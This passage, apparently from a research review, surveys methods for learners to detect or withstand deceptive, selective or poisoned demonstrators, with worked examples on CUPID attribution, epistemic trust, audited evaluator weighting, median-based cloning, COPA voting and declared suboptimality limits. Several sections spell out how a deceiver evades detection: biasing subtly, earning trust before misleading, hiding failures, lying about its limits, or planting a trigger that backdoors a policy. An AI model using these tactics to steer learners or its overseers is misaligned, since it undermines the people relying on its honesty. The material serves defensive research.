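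Random biases tend to cancel out, but a deceiver's bias does not. Suppose the behaviour of three demonstrators implies weights of −7, −7 and −1 for thin ice. A shared weight of −7 with deviations of 0, 0 and 6 fits perfectly, but so does a shared weight of −1 with deviations of −6, −6 and 0. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is not the only solution, so they cannot guarantee that the learner will find it. Their practical version penalizes squared deviations, which in this example would put the shared weight at the average, −5. If the third demonstrator were a deceiver, it would have moved the estimate a third of the way from −7 to its own weight of −1. The update for $\theta$ also gives precise demonstrators more influence, and a deceiver may be very precise.

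### Tracing failures back to demonstrations

Agreement and skill are only indirect signs of whether a demonstration will help. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, instead let a cloned robot policy loose on the task and trace its successes and failures back to the demonstrations behind them. For each action $(s',a')$ that the robot takes in a test run $\tau$, they estimate how much each demonstrated step $(s,a)$ made that action more likely. They call this $I$, and calculate it from gradients without retraining the policy. The score of a demonstration $\xi$ is

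$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi} I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $R(\tau)$ is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. A demonstration gets a low score if it encouraged what the robot did in failed runs. The engineer removes the lowest-scoring demonstrations and trains again.

Every demonstration in these experiments showed a robot completing its task, yet some harmed the policy trained on them. In one task, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. The robot slid the bin in two thirds of the demonstrations and picked it up and moved it in the rest. Agia and colleagues then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked reliably. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. After they filtered or selected demonstrations by score, the policy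 succeeded in 84 to 88% of runs.

In another task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. Horizontal pulls were more common in front of a white background, so the policy learned to pull horizontally when it saw white. It succeeded in 44% of runs before the filtering and 84% after. Rating the demonstrations by quality did not help in either task, because the harmful demonstrations were smoother. *TraceGuard* (2026), which filters poisoned collections of images and text, likewise treats data quality and malicious influence as separate targets.

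The white background worked much like the patch that made the racing policy accelerate. Agia and colleagues could trace it because every test run had a white background. They used only 25 real test runs for each task. If one run in ten is foggy, there is a 7% chance that none of the 25 will be. If a trigger appears in one run in a thousand, there is a 98% chance that it will appear in none of them, and then nothing will be traced to the demonstrations that planted it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) adds that the scores can be very noisy with few test runs.

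These experiments included no deceivers, but the method does not depend on the demonstrator's motive. It would catch a deceiver's records if they led to failures in testing, along with the records of honest people who slid the bin when sliding worked. It therefore cannot identify whom the learner should distrust next time.

### Judging a demonstrator by results

To decide whom to distrust, a learner has to draw conclusions about the demonstrator from how its advice turns out. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, modelled how children do this with people who tell them the names of objects. The child hears a label $\ell$ and infers the true label $s$, whether the speaker is knowledgeable ($k$) and whether the speaker means to help ($h$), all at once:

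$$P(s,k,h \mid \ell) \propto P(\ell \mid s,k,h)\,P(s)\,P(k)\,P(h)$$

If the child already knows that the object is a ball, $s$ is fixed, and the child learns only about the speaker from the label. The child can then apply that judgement to objects it doesn't know. In the model, an ignorant speaker believes a random label, a helpful one tries to pass on its belief, and an unhelpful one tries to prevent this. With a mild initial bias towards trust, the model matched four-year-olds' choices in four experiments. In one of them, children who had heard that a speaker was "a big liar" looked for a sweet under the cup the speaker had not pointed to. A follow-up by Eaves, one of the model's creators, found that children's reasoning about intent develops with age, while their reasoning about knowledge hardly changes.

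A learner can most easily tell intent to mislead from ignorance when there are few options. Suppose a speaker has been wrong ten times in a row. With two possible labels, a speaker guessing at random would do this only once in 1,024 attempts, so the speaker probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. With ten labels, a guesser would do it 35% of the time, so the record is weak evidence of intent.

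A biased source is harder to recognize than one that lies. Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, had 123 adults use reports from invented news stations to judge which of two policies, blue or green, was better. Each report gave the votes of five experts. Participants had 28 rounds with each station and were told the right answer after every round. They learned to follow a helpful station, largely ignore a random one and reverse the advice of one that was usually wrong.

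The most difficult station resembled a selective demonstrator. Each of its five experts voted for blue 90% of the time when blue was better, but 50% of the time when green was better. When three of the five voted for blue, the probability that blue was better was only 19%. Participants estimated it at about 50%, so they noticed the bias but corrected for only part of it. When Schulz and colleagues made the feedback less reliable, people struggled to notice the bias at all.

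### How long detection takes

The same reasoning shows how quickly a learner could detect a deceiver. Suppose a helpful demonstrator's advice fails 20% of the time and a crude deceiver's fails 80% of the time. The learner starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the demonstrator is a deceiver. Each failure is four times as likely to come from a deceiver, so the learner multiplies those odds by 4 after each failure and divides them by 4 after each success. After three failures in a row, the odds of deception are 64 to 9, a probability of 0.88.

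Suppose the learner stops listening once the odds are 9 to 1 against the demonstrator, which takes four more failures than successes. A crude deceiver's failures outnumber its successes by 0.6 a round on average, so the learner needs $4/0.6$, or about 7 rounds. The risk of ever rejecting a helpful demonstrator this way is only 1 in 256.

A deceiver whose advice fails 30% of the time is much harder to catch. A failure now multiplies the odds of deception by only 1.5, and a success multiplies them by 0.875. The logarithm of the odds therefore rises by an average of

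$$0.3\ln 1.5 + 0.7\ln 0.875 \approx 0.028$$

per round. To go from 9 to 1 in favour to 9 to 1 against, it has to rise by $\ln 81 \approx 4.39$. That takes about 156 rounds, or nearer 160 because the last failure usually carries the odds past the threshold.

| Deceiver's advice fails | Rounds until detection | Extra failures by then |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 | 4 |
| 30% | 160 | 16 |
| 25% | 600 | 30 |

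The last column shows the number of failures beyond those a helpful demonstrator would have caused. The subtler deceiver does less harm per round but more in total before the learner detects it. Halving the excess failure rate makes detection take roughly four times as long and roughly doubles the total harm.

These figures are for a learner that knows what kind of deceiver to look for. Suppose it is looking for the crude kind but meets a deceiver whose advice fails 30% of the time. After ten typical rounds, with three failures and seven successes, the odds it gives that the demonstrator is helpful have risen from 9:1 to 2,304:1. Further rounds will usually make it even more confident.

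A deceiver can also earn trust first. If a demonstrator behaves helpfully for 20 rounds, with 16 successes and 4 failures, and then becomes a crude deceiver, the learner needs 27 more rounds to catch it instead of 7. A learner that gave less weight to old rounds would react sooner, but would also make more false accusations. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) proposes that a learner estimate whether it would learn more about the best action from an expert's next outcome or from a trial of its own. This would let a learner turn away from an unhelpful expert, but the proposal assumes the expert's policy never changes.

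### Auditing with rare checks

To count failures, the learner must also be able to recognize them. The forager that copied the staged trips gets 5 units a round at patch A, which looks like a success unless the forager knows that patch B would have given it 6. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* points out that judging informants by their accuracy requires a track record and independent knowledge.

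A learner cannot rely on its existing beliefs alone to tell whether a source is steering it, because those beliefs may have come from that source. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) describes simulated learners that trusted a source more when its reports fitted what they already believed. This did not protect them from sources that were wrong more often than right. When sources were highly reliable, these learners were less accurate than learners whose trust never changed.

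In February 2026, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, proposed checking sources against occasional facts. Their learner gets ratings of its actions from several evaluators instead of demonstrations, but the same idea could apply to demonstrators. On about 10% of its steps, it also gets a trustworthy signal $z$, such as a safety rule. It then reduces the weight of each evaluator $m$ according to how far that evaluator's rating $y_m$ was from $z$:

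$$w_m \leftarrow w_m\, e^{-\eta\,|y_m - z|}$$

It trains on the weighted average of the ratings, so it does not have to learn the task from the rare checks themselves.

In one test, a grid contained a goal, some lava and a worthless sweet. Four fifths of the evaluators praised the sweet and rated stepping into lava −1, although the true reward was −50. With $\eta = 0.5$, a single check in the lava divides each liar's weight by $e^{24.5}$, or more than 10 billion, relative to an honest evaluator. A learner that used the average or median rating pursued the sweet, while the audited learner recovered the safe policy.

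Ghasemi and Crowley also varied the share of biased evaluators in a simpler task with ten options. A standard method estimates each evaluator's reliability from how well the evaluators agree. It did best when 20% were biased, and its performance collapsed when 60% were. The share had little effect on the audited learner until all the evaluators were biased. The learner then distrusted them all, so it acted at random.

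How much this protects a learner depends on what the checks cover. If they cover only lava, an evaluator could tell the truth about lava and lie about the sweet, and the learner would still give it full weight. The theoretical guarantee avoids this problem by assuming that the checks give an unbiased estimate of the true reward everywhere. In a test with a simulated hopping robot, the checks used the true reward, far more information than a safety rule would supply.

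Even with such checks, the guarantee covers only biases greater than twice the noise $\sigma$ in the checks. Ghasemi and Crowley argue that an evaluator with a smaller bias is no longer effectively adversarial, but that depends on how close the options are in value. Any bias above 1 can mislead a forager choosing between 6 units at a shared patch B and 5 at patch A, and if $\sigma$ is more than 0.5, the guarantee doesn't cover biases between 1 and $2\sigma$.

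### When honest and selective displays match

No method of detection can work if an honest demonstrator and a steering one would show the learner the same things. Bayes' rule makes this explicit for a display $D$:

$$\frac{P(\text{selective} \mid D)}{P(\text{honest} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{selective})}{P(D \mid \text{honest})} \times \frac{P(\text{selective})}{P(\text{honest})}$$

If both demonstrators would produce $D$ with the same probability, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the learner's suspicion does not change. If this holds for every possible display, any test will flag both demonstrators equally often, however much data or computing power the learner has.

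A demonstrator can make the risky action's 30% success rate look like 40% by hiding some of the failures at random. An honest demonstrator whose action really succeeds 40% of the time would produce the same mix of records. If the learner sees only the records and doesn't know the true rate, even a million of them won't help it tell the two demonstrators apart, and will only make it more certain of the 40%.

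The learner therefore needs information that the two demonstrators cannot both provide, such as a full log of attempts. The selective demonstrator has hidden 250 of its 1,000 attempts. If a system outside the demonstrator's control has numbered the attempts, the learner can ask for ten at random and has a 94% chance of picking at least one that is missing. It does not need to inspect the whole log. Once it knows that attempts are missing, it can assume the worst about them, as in the unravelling argument.

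Letting the learner choose where the demonstration starts also helps. On the six-cell grid, if the learner asks for a run from the top right corner, the demonstrator must either reveal how strongly it prefers to avoid the grey cell or mislead the learner by crossing it and taking the extra penalty.

A second source can expose the selection if its records were chosen differently. About 84 unselected records of the risky action would replace the tries the learner would otherwise have to make itself. But another demonstrator that hides the same proportion of failures would only confirm the false rate. Every method that relies on agreement has this weakness. Two demonstrators can share a bias without planning to, for instance if both draw on a store that keeps mostly successful runs.

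General knowledge about the task can protect even a learner that cannot identify the deceiver. Suppose the learner knows that risky actions of this kind never succeed more than 35% of the time. A demonstrator that wants to pass as honest can then hide failures only until its records show a 35% success rate. At that rate the risky action appears to be worth 0.25 a round, less than the safe action's 1, so the learner keeps playing safe without finding out whether the demonstrator was hiding anything.

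## Which training designs make a learner harder to steer?

The learner that ruled out success rates above 35% was protected from the misleading display even though it didn't know who was honest. Designers can build similar protection into training, for example by letting the learner's own reward override what it copies, or by limiting how much any one source can influence the learner. Each design still allows some manipulations, and several also reduce what the learner gains from a good teacher.

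### Letting own reward overrule copying

Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, built a learner that uses its own experience to decide whom to copy. It chooses repeatedly among actions with unknown payoffs and sees what its companions choose, but not what they earn. From its own results, it calculates the probability $p(a)$ that action $a$ is the best one. From companion $i$'s recent choices, it estimates how often that companion takes each action, $q_i(a)$. With the paper's settings, the companion's score is

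$$S_i = \sum_a p(a)\,q_i(a)^2,$$

and the learner's own score is $\sum_a p(a)^3$. If a companion has the highest score, the learner chooses each action with a probability proportional to $p(a)\,q_i(a)^2$. Otherwise, it relies on its own estimates.

A companion scores well if it concentrates on actions that have worked well for the learner. One that acts at random can never outscore the learner, and one that always takes a bad action loses its score as the learner finds out how bad the action is. A good score also fades quickly, because each observed choice loses half its weight in about seven rounds.

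Mirzaei and colleagues tested this over 500 runs of 2,000 trials, using ten actions that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities between 5% and 90%. When the learner's only companion was hostile and always took the worst action, the learner soon went back to learning alone. In a group with three hostile companions, two random ones and one that always took the best action, it never copied the hostile or random ones. Two earlier methods, which assume that companions are right more often than chance, did poorly in such groups. But one of them tended to do better than the new learner when the only companion was an expert, because the new learner needs some experience of its own before it can recognize an expert.

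The hostile companions were easy to reject because they followed a fixed rule and chose the worst action. For a while, the learner copied a companion that always took the second-best action, which was rewarded 70% of the time. By a standard calculation, a learner needs about 59 trials of each action to reliably tell a 70% reward rate from a 90% one, but only a few to tell 5% from 90%.

The two foragers show how long a mild deception can last. Suppose payoffs at each patch vary from round to round with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 3, and the learner wants to detect a difference $\Delta$ of 1 unit between patch A and a shared patch B. For a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, the number of trials it needs at each patch is

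$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 9 \times 7.84}{1} \approx 141.$$

If patch A were better, the learner would lose 141 units over 141 trials at B, so the test is worthwhile only if the learner will keep foraging for a long time. To detect a loss of half a unit per trial, it would need about 564 trials at each patch.

Mirzaei and colleagues' learner might take even longer. With two options, a schemer that always chooses A scores about $p(A)$, which is higher than the learner's own score when $p(A)$ is above roughly one third. The learner therefore follows the schemer to A even when its own evidence mildly favours B. While it follows, it chooses B in only about 1% of rounds, so it learns about B very slowly. Mirzaei and colleagues prove that the learner eventually settles on the best action, but their proof doesn't limit how long that can take.

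Some students that had trained on altered reasoning traces recovered after training on their own reward. But reward cannot correct a belief that the learner never tests, and some beliefs, such as that the ice on a lake is thin, may be too dangerous to test. If the demonstrator can change the payoffs through its own play, the learner also needs a no-swap-regret algorithm to resist steering.

Copying can also be so strong that own reward never overrules it. Bontemps and Banerjee (2026), in *Learning Whom to Trust*, simulated groups of agents that learn the value $Q(a)$ of two actions from their own rewards. Before each choice, an agent adds a bonus for what its neighbours last did:

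$$V(a) = Q(a) + \lambda \sum_{j \text{ chose } a} W_j C_j$$

Each neighbour $j$ has a weight $W_j$ in the network and a confidence $C_j$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of copying. The agents also learned from their neighbours' results. Moderate copying helped groups correct early mistakes, but strong copying could lock a whole group into the worse action.

A small shift in the group's choices begins to amplify itself when $\lambda$ exceeds

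$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta\, h\, C_0}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise in each decision, $\beta$ is the agent's sensitivity to differences in value, $h$ is how much evidence it needs before it acts, and $C_0$ is its confidence when both actions look equally good. Agents that respond strongly to small differences in value therefore tolerate less copying.

In the foraging example, suppose the learner correctly values A at 5 and a shared B at 6. If all its neighbours go to A with a confidence of 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 2, the bonus raises A to 6.6, so the learner will usually go to A despite its accurate estimates. More trials of B would not change this, because the bonus is added however much the learner knows. Mirzaei and colleagues' rule instead multiplies the companion's influence by $p(a)$, so the influence falls to zero once the learner is sure that an action is bad.

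Bontemps and Banerjee also found that weighting neighbours by their confidence made wrong consensus more common. In their model, an agent's confidence rises with the strength of its evidence and falls with the time it takes to decide, so a confident agent can still be wrong. None of the simulated agents tried to mislead the others, but a manipulative agent could exploit this weighting by moving to its preferred option without hesitation.

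### Training with misleading companions

Mirzaei and colleagues programmed their rule for choosing companions, but training could produce a similar rule if the learner met good, useless and hostile companions and did better when it told them apart. The agent that followed the anti-expert had no such training. Bhoopchand and colleagues proposed varying the companions in 2022, but nobody seems to have tested the idea directly by exposing a trained follower to new kinds of misleading companion.

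The earlier calculation about penalties assumed that 1% of the companions in training were misleading, and two penalties raised the probability that a companion was misleading to 80%. If 10% were misleading, two penalties would raise that probability to 98%.

This training would protect the agent only against companions like those it had met. If a new companion leads it to even one correct sphere, the agent can rule out the kind that is always wrong. It will then attribute all later penalties to its own mistakes, even if the companion misleads it half the time. If the designer replaces half of the hostile companions in training with ones that are wrong half the time, three penalties in six spheres raise the probability that a companion is of this new kind to 89%. A companion that misleads the agent in one round out of twenty would still be hard to distinguish from an honest one.

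Designers could instead train the misleading companions to find deceptions that still work on the learner, then retrain the learner against them. This would probably cover more kinds of deception, but it would also produce agents skilled at steering other learners. The proportion of misleading companions also matters. In the foraging example, if they made up more than about 23% of the demonstrators and the learner could not tell which ones they were, it would learn to ignore every demonstrator.

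Selective copying also needs a cue that a manipulator cannot fake. In Ndousse and colleagues' game, an expert's colour reliably indicated its success. If experts could choose their colour, a manipulator would pick the colour of a successful expert.

### Learning from the median

A learner that trains on a fixed set of records can limit the influence of each record. An ordinary behaviour cloner minimizes its average prediction error, which a few extreme records can shift a long way. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the average with a median of averages. The method randomly divides the state-action pairs into small batches and computes the average error in each. It then updates the policy on the batch with the median error.

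The batches have to be small enough that most contain no corrupted pair. If a share $\epsilon$ of the pairs is corrupted, the batch size $b$ must satisfy

$$b \le \frac{1}{3\epsilon}.$$

If 10% of 60,000 pairs are corrupted, the method can split them into 20,000 batches of three. The 6,000 corrupted pairs can spoil at most 6,000 batches, or 30%, so the median error is still typical of a clean batch.

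The full method also trains a rival policy $\pi'$ and solves

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\pi'}\;\operatorname{median}_j\big(\ell_j(\pi) - \ell_j(\pi')\big),$$

where $\ell_j$ is the average error on batch $j$. The rival looks for a policy that does better on the median batch. If the main policy already matches the expert, the rival can gain little.

Liu and colleagues tested this on four simulated walking robots, replacing the expert's actions with random or extreme ones in up to 20% of the pairs. Their cloner performed almost as well as one trained on clean data, while an ordinary cloner did far worse and did not recover with more data.

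These tests scattered the errors at random across individual actions, whereas a dishonest demonstrator can concentrate them. The theoretical guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses which pairs to corrupt, but it limits only the average error over the situations the expert visits. If the genuine foragers never went out in fog, the learned policy could be completely wrong in fog and still satisfy the guarantee. The method can also discard rare but genuine records, such as the only three runs that show how to handle an emergency, because they may look like corruption.

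### Fifty policies and a vote

Voting among separately trained policies can guarantee that a limited number of falsified trajectories won't change an individual decision. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, studied reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, some of which an attacker may have falsified. They divide the trajectories into groups, train a policy on each group, and take the action that most policies choose. Each trajectory's contents alone determine its group, so adding or removing one trajectory changes the data of only one policy.

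If $n_1$ policies choose the leading action and $n_2$ choose the runner-up, the number of changes that cannot affect the decision is

$$K = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the leader. Suppose 50 policies vote 40 to 10. Fourteen added trajectories can at worst switch 14 votes, which leaves 26 to 24, so the action stays the same. A fifteenth could produce a tie. Replacing a genuine trajectory with a false one counts as two changes, since the two may belong to different groups, so the same vote withstands only seven replacements. Withholding a trajectory counts as one change, which means that the certificate also covers some selective display.

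Voting can help against three staged trips in fog, where comparing demonstrations did not. The trips can affect at most three of the 50 policies. If the other 47 apply what they learned in clear weather and go to patch B, the vote is 47 to 3. But policies trained without any foggy data may disagree. If the 47 split 25 to 22 in favour of B, the three staged trips bring the vote to a tie.

Wu and colleagues also tried counting votes over several recent moments. In one of their examples, six policies are split 3 to 3, so a single change could alter the action. Over the last seven moments, however, their votes add up to 36 and 6, and the decision withstands two changes. This works when the right action rarely changes from one moment to the next, and otherwise it can greatly reduce performance. The table gives average scores for 50 policies trained with a standard algorithm:

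| Environment | Votes from the current moment | Votes from the last four moments |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway (crossing a road) | 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Breakout (bouncing a ball) | 60.3 | 15.0 |
| Highway (simulated driving) | 29.1 | 13.4 |

Voting also means training 50 policies, each on about a fiftieth of the data, which could be too little for a difficult task.

The certificate only covers a limited number of dishonest trajectories, so a single demonstrator that contributes enough of them can still change the outcome. Designers could put all of one demonstrator's trajectories in the same group. The 40-to-10 vote would then withstand 14 dishonest demonstrators, however many trajectories each one added, provided that none could contribute under several names. The certificate gives no protection against an attacker that can alter every recording. If every recorded lap contained the patch that made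 the racing policy accelerate, all 50 policies could learn the same backdoor and vote to accelerate.

### Declaring how wrong a demonstrator may be

Learners that infer rewards can limit the effect of repetition in another way. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, attach to each demonstrator $k$ a declared limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far its behaviour falls short of the best possible. The learner then keeps every reward $r$ that is consistent with all the limits:

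$$\max_{\pi} V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

$V_r(\pi)$ is the discounted average reward per step that policy $\pi$ collects under $r$, and the values of $r$ sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. Each demonstrator can only remove reward functions from the set, and a second demonstrator with the same behaviour and limit removes nothing more. In a maximum entropy learner, by contrast, repeating demonstrations increases their influence. Kim and colleagues prove that enough bad demonstrators can make such a learner strongly prefer the worse of two options, even when one demonstrator is nearly perfect.

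They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. The table shows how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred reward, so a lower figure is better:

| Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Declared limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

A second test used a small language model trained to score answers to arithmetic tasks that required five tools. Each demonstrator could use only one. With all five demonstrators, the model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. A maximum entropy version did so only 32% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. The demonstrators in both tests were incompetent at most of the task, but none was trying to mislead.

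Even with true limits, the number of bad demonstrators can matter, as an invented example with the two patches shows. One good forager goes to B 90% of the time and has a limit of 0.1. Nine others always go to A, with a limit of 1, which rules nothing out. The good forager's limit implies that A can be at most $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$ better than B. From the rewards that remain possible, Kim and colleagues choose the one that most favours the average demonstrator over some poor baseline policy. If the baseline picks a patch at random, this choice makes A better by 0.11, because most foragers go there. A learner that acts on this reward will go to A every time. Kim and colleagues suggest adding comparisons between demonstrators where these are known. If the learner knew that the good forager did better than the others, it could infer that B is the better patch.

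A false declaration does more damage. Kim and colleagues assume that the declared limits never exclude the true reward, and did not test false limits. Suppose B is really worth 0.7 and A is worth 0.3. A schemer that always goes to A falls short by 0.4 but declares a limit of 0. The learner must then discard every reward under which B is better, including the true one. Together with the good forager's limit, this leaves only rewards that make A equal to B or up to 0.11 better. Adding honest foragers cannot restore the true reward, because demonstrators can only remove rewards. A single liar would have little influence if the learner used a median or a vote instead.

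The learner also gets no warning when the limits are wrong. A reward that values everything equally makes every demonstrator optimal and so satisfies any limits, so the set of possible rewards is never empty, even when the declared limits contradict each other. The designer should therefore base the limits on an independent check of each demonstrator, and make them generous when in doubt. A limit of 0.4 for the schemer would have kept the true reward in the set, although the learner would then have learned less from the schemer's trips. Where the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring the learner's performance in validation.

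### Assuming that the demonstrator means to teach

A learner can also draw conclusions from why the demonstrator chose a particular display. Brown and Niekum built a Bayesian learner that expects a helpful teacher. It looks for a reward $R$ that makes the demonstrations $D$ appear both optimal and well chosen:

$$P(D \mid R) \propto e^{-\lambda\, G(D,R)} \prod_{(s,a)\in D} P(a \mid s, R)$$

The product measures how well the actions fit the reward, as in ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. To calculate $G$, the learner works out which demonstrations would best teach $R$, then measures how much the actual demonstrations differ from those in informativeness. $\lambda$ is the learner's confidence that the demonstrator is trying to be informative. When $\lambda = 0$, the learner is an ordinary Bayesian learner.

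In one example, an agent moves along a row of orange, white and black cells, and the learner sees one short trajectory. Several preferences explain the trajectory equally well. A learner that assumes the agent is teaching it concludes that orange and black are equally good and both better than white. If black were the best, a good teacher would have started at the far left and walked all the way to the right.

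Brown and Niekum also tested the learner on inferring which of four bins a ball should go into. They drew 50 random rewards and chose informative demonstrations for each. The learner that expected a teacher learned more efficiently than the ordinary one. Expecting a teacher takes extra computation, because the learner has to solve a teaching problem for each reward it considers.

Brown and Niekum's experiments used only good teachers, but the same inference gives a bad one more power. On the six-cell grid, the path along the bottom row left an ordinary learner with a 52% chance of choosing weights that send it through the grey cell from the top right corner. Suppose the learner expects a helpful teacher. If grey were bad enough to justify a detour, such a teacher would nearly always demonstrate the detour and would show the bottom row only 5% of the time, say. If grey were only slightly bad,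 it might show the bottom row half the time. The probability that the learner should cross the grey cell is then

$$\frac{0.52 \times 0.5}{0.52 \times 0.5 + 0.48 \times 0.05} \approx 92\%.$$

A demonstrator that avoids the grey cell but aims to get the learner to cross it can therefore come close to that goal by showing its ordinary path along the bottom row, without incurring the extra penalty for crossing. The learner still gives the true reward a very low but nonzero probability.

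The learner can reduce this risk by allowing for bad intentions. Suppose it assumes that one in five demonstrators that avoid grey would hide the detour on purpose. The chance of seeing the bottom row from a demonstrator that avoids grey then rises from 5% to $0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 24\%$, and the probability that the learner should cross falls from 92% to 69%. The learner would also reach only 69% if an honest teacher were showing it that grey is only slightly bad, so that teacher would need more demonstrations to convince it.
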